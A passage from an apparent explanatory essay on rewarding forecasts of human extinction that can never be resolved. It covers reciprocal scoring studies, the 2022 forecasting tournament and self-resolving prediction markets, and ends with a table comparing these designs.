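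A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, with and without various policies, and earned bonuses for matching the other team. Although the teams didn't communicate, they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, far below the actual number of just under 379,000, so close agreement between teams doesn't guarantee accuracy.

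In a survey afterward, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only about 15%. People with unusual views should be the most tempted to do this. If Alice thinks extinction has a 30% chance but expects the other team's median to be 1%, she earns the most by writing 1%.

The 2022 tournament used this kind of scoring for extinction forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Those who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates. They may have had better judgment, but people with typical views may also find it easier to predict what others will say.

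The method would also miss a mistake that everyone shared. If the wording of a question pushes two teams' estimates in the same direction, the estimates will still match. When the organizers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but nobody had tested this.

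### A market that ends at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn the same idea into a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the true outcome, and earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the market toward that forecast.

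Suppose the forecast for extinction is 10% when Alice arrives, and she raises it to 20%. If the final forecast is r, her score is

r × ln(0.20 / 0.10) + (1 − r) × ln(0.80 / 0.90).

She scores about 0.085 if r is 25% and about −0.077 if r is 5%. At $100 per point, she would gain $8.50 or lose $7.70.

Alice might try to win by misleading the people who forecast after her. The design discourages this by paying a flat fee to the last few forecasters, so she is scored only if enough people add their own information after her. That information should outweigh any false impression she created. Because the market closes at a random time, nobody knows who will be last. With a 1% chance of closing after each forecast, the market would have about 100 forecasters on average.

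Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, each person does best by being honest too. They also show that if everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything from the scoring rule, which makes that arrangement unattractive. The proof requires forecasters to be fully rational, to start from the same prior probabilities, and to have separate pieces of information that are independent of each other given the true answer.

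These assumptions fit disagreements about doom badly. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities and know each other's conclusions should end up agreeing. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for four months with money at stake, and neither group changed the other's views much. Many people who worry about AI have also read the same essays, so their opinions are not fully independent information.

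Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their design. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a related market in which people bet on whether scientific studies would replicate. The researchers paid them according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had thought they were betting on the actual results, so this doesn't show how well a market would predict if traders knew it would never be checked. The review compares such a market to a bubble, since the value of its contracts depends only on what later traders say.

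### What each design measures

| Design | What determines the payment | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a protective law | Whether the law passes | An event correlated with survival |
| Paid conversation or public credit | The other person's time or change of mind | How much the buyer values persuading people |
| Exchange of labor | The hours each person works | Urgency, mixed with trust and research tastes |
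| Refuge ticket | Demand for shelter | Disasters that a refuge would survive |
| Expert judgment in 2100 | What surviving experts think | Opinions in futures where humanity survived |
| Reciprocal scoring | Another team's forecasts | Present opinion |
| Self-resolving market | The last forecast | Present opinion |

None of these designs measures the chance of extinction directly. The refuge ticket comes closest for lesser disasters, because its holder has a personal reason to judge the danger correctly. For extinction, reciprocal scoring is the most practical. It has worked in an experiment, and it can pay within weeks, so impatience, default and access to credit hardly matter. But it scores forecasters only against one another's forecasts, so if they all put the chance of extinction at a fifth of its true value, whoever matches that figure most closely will win the prize.
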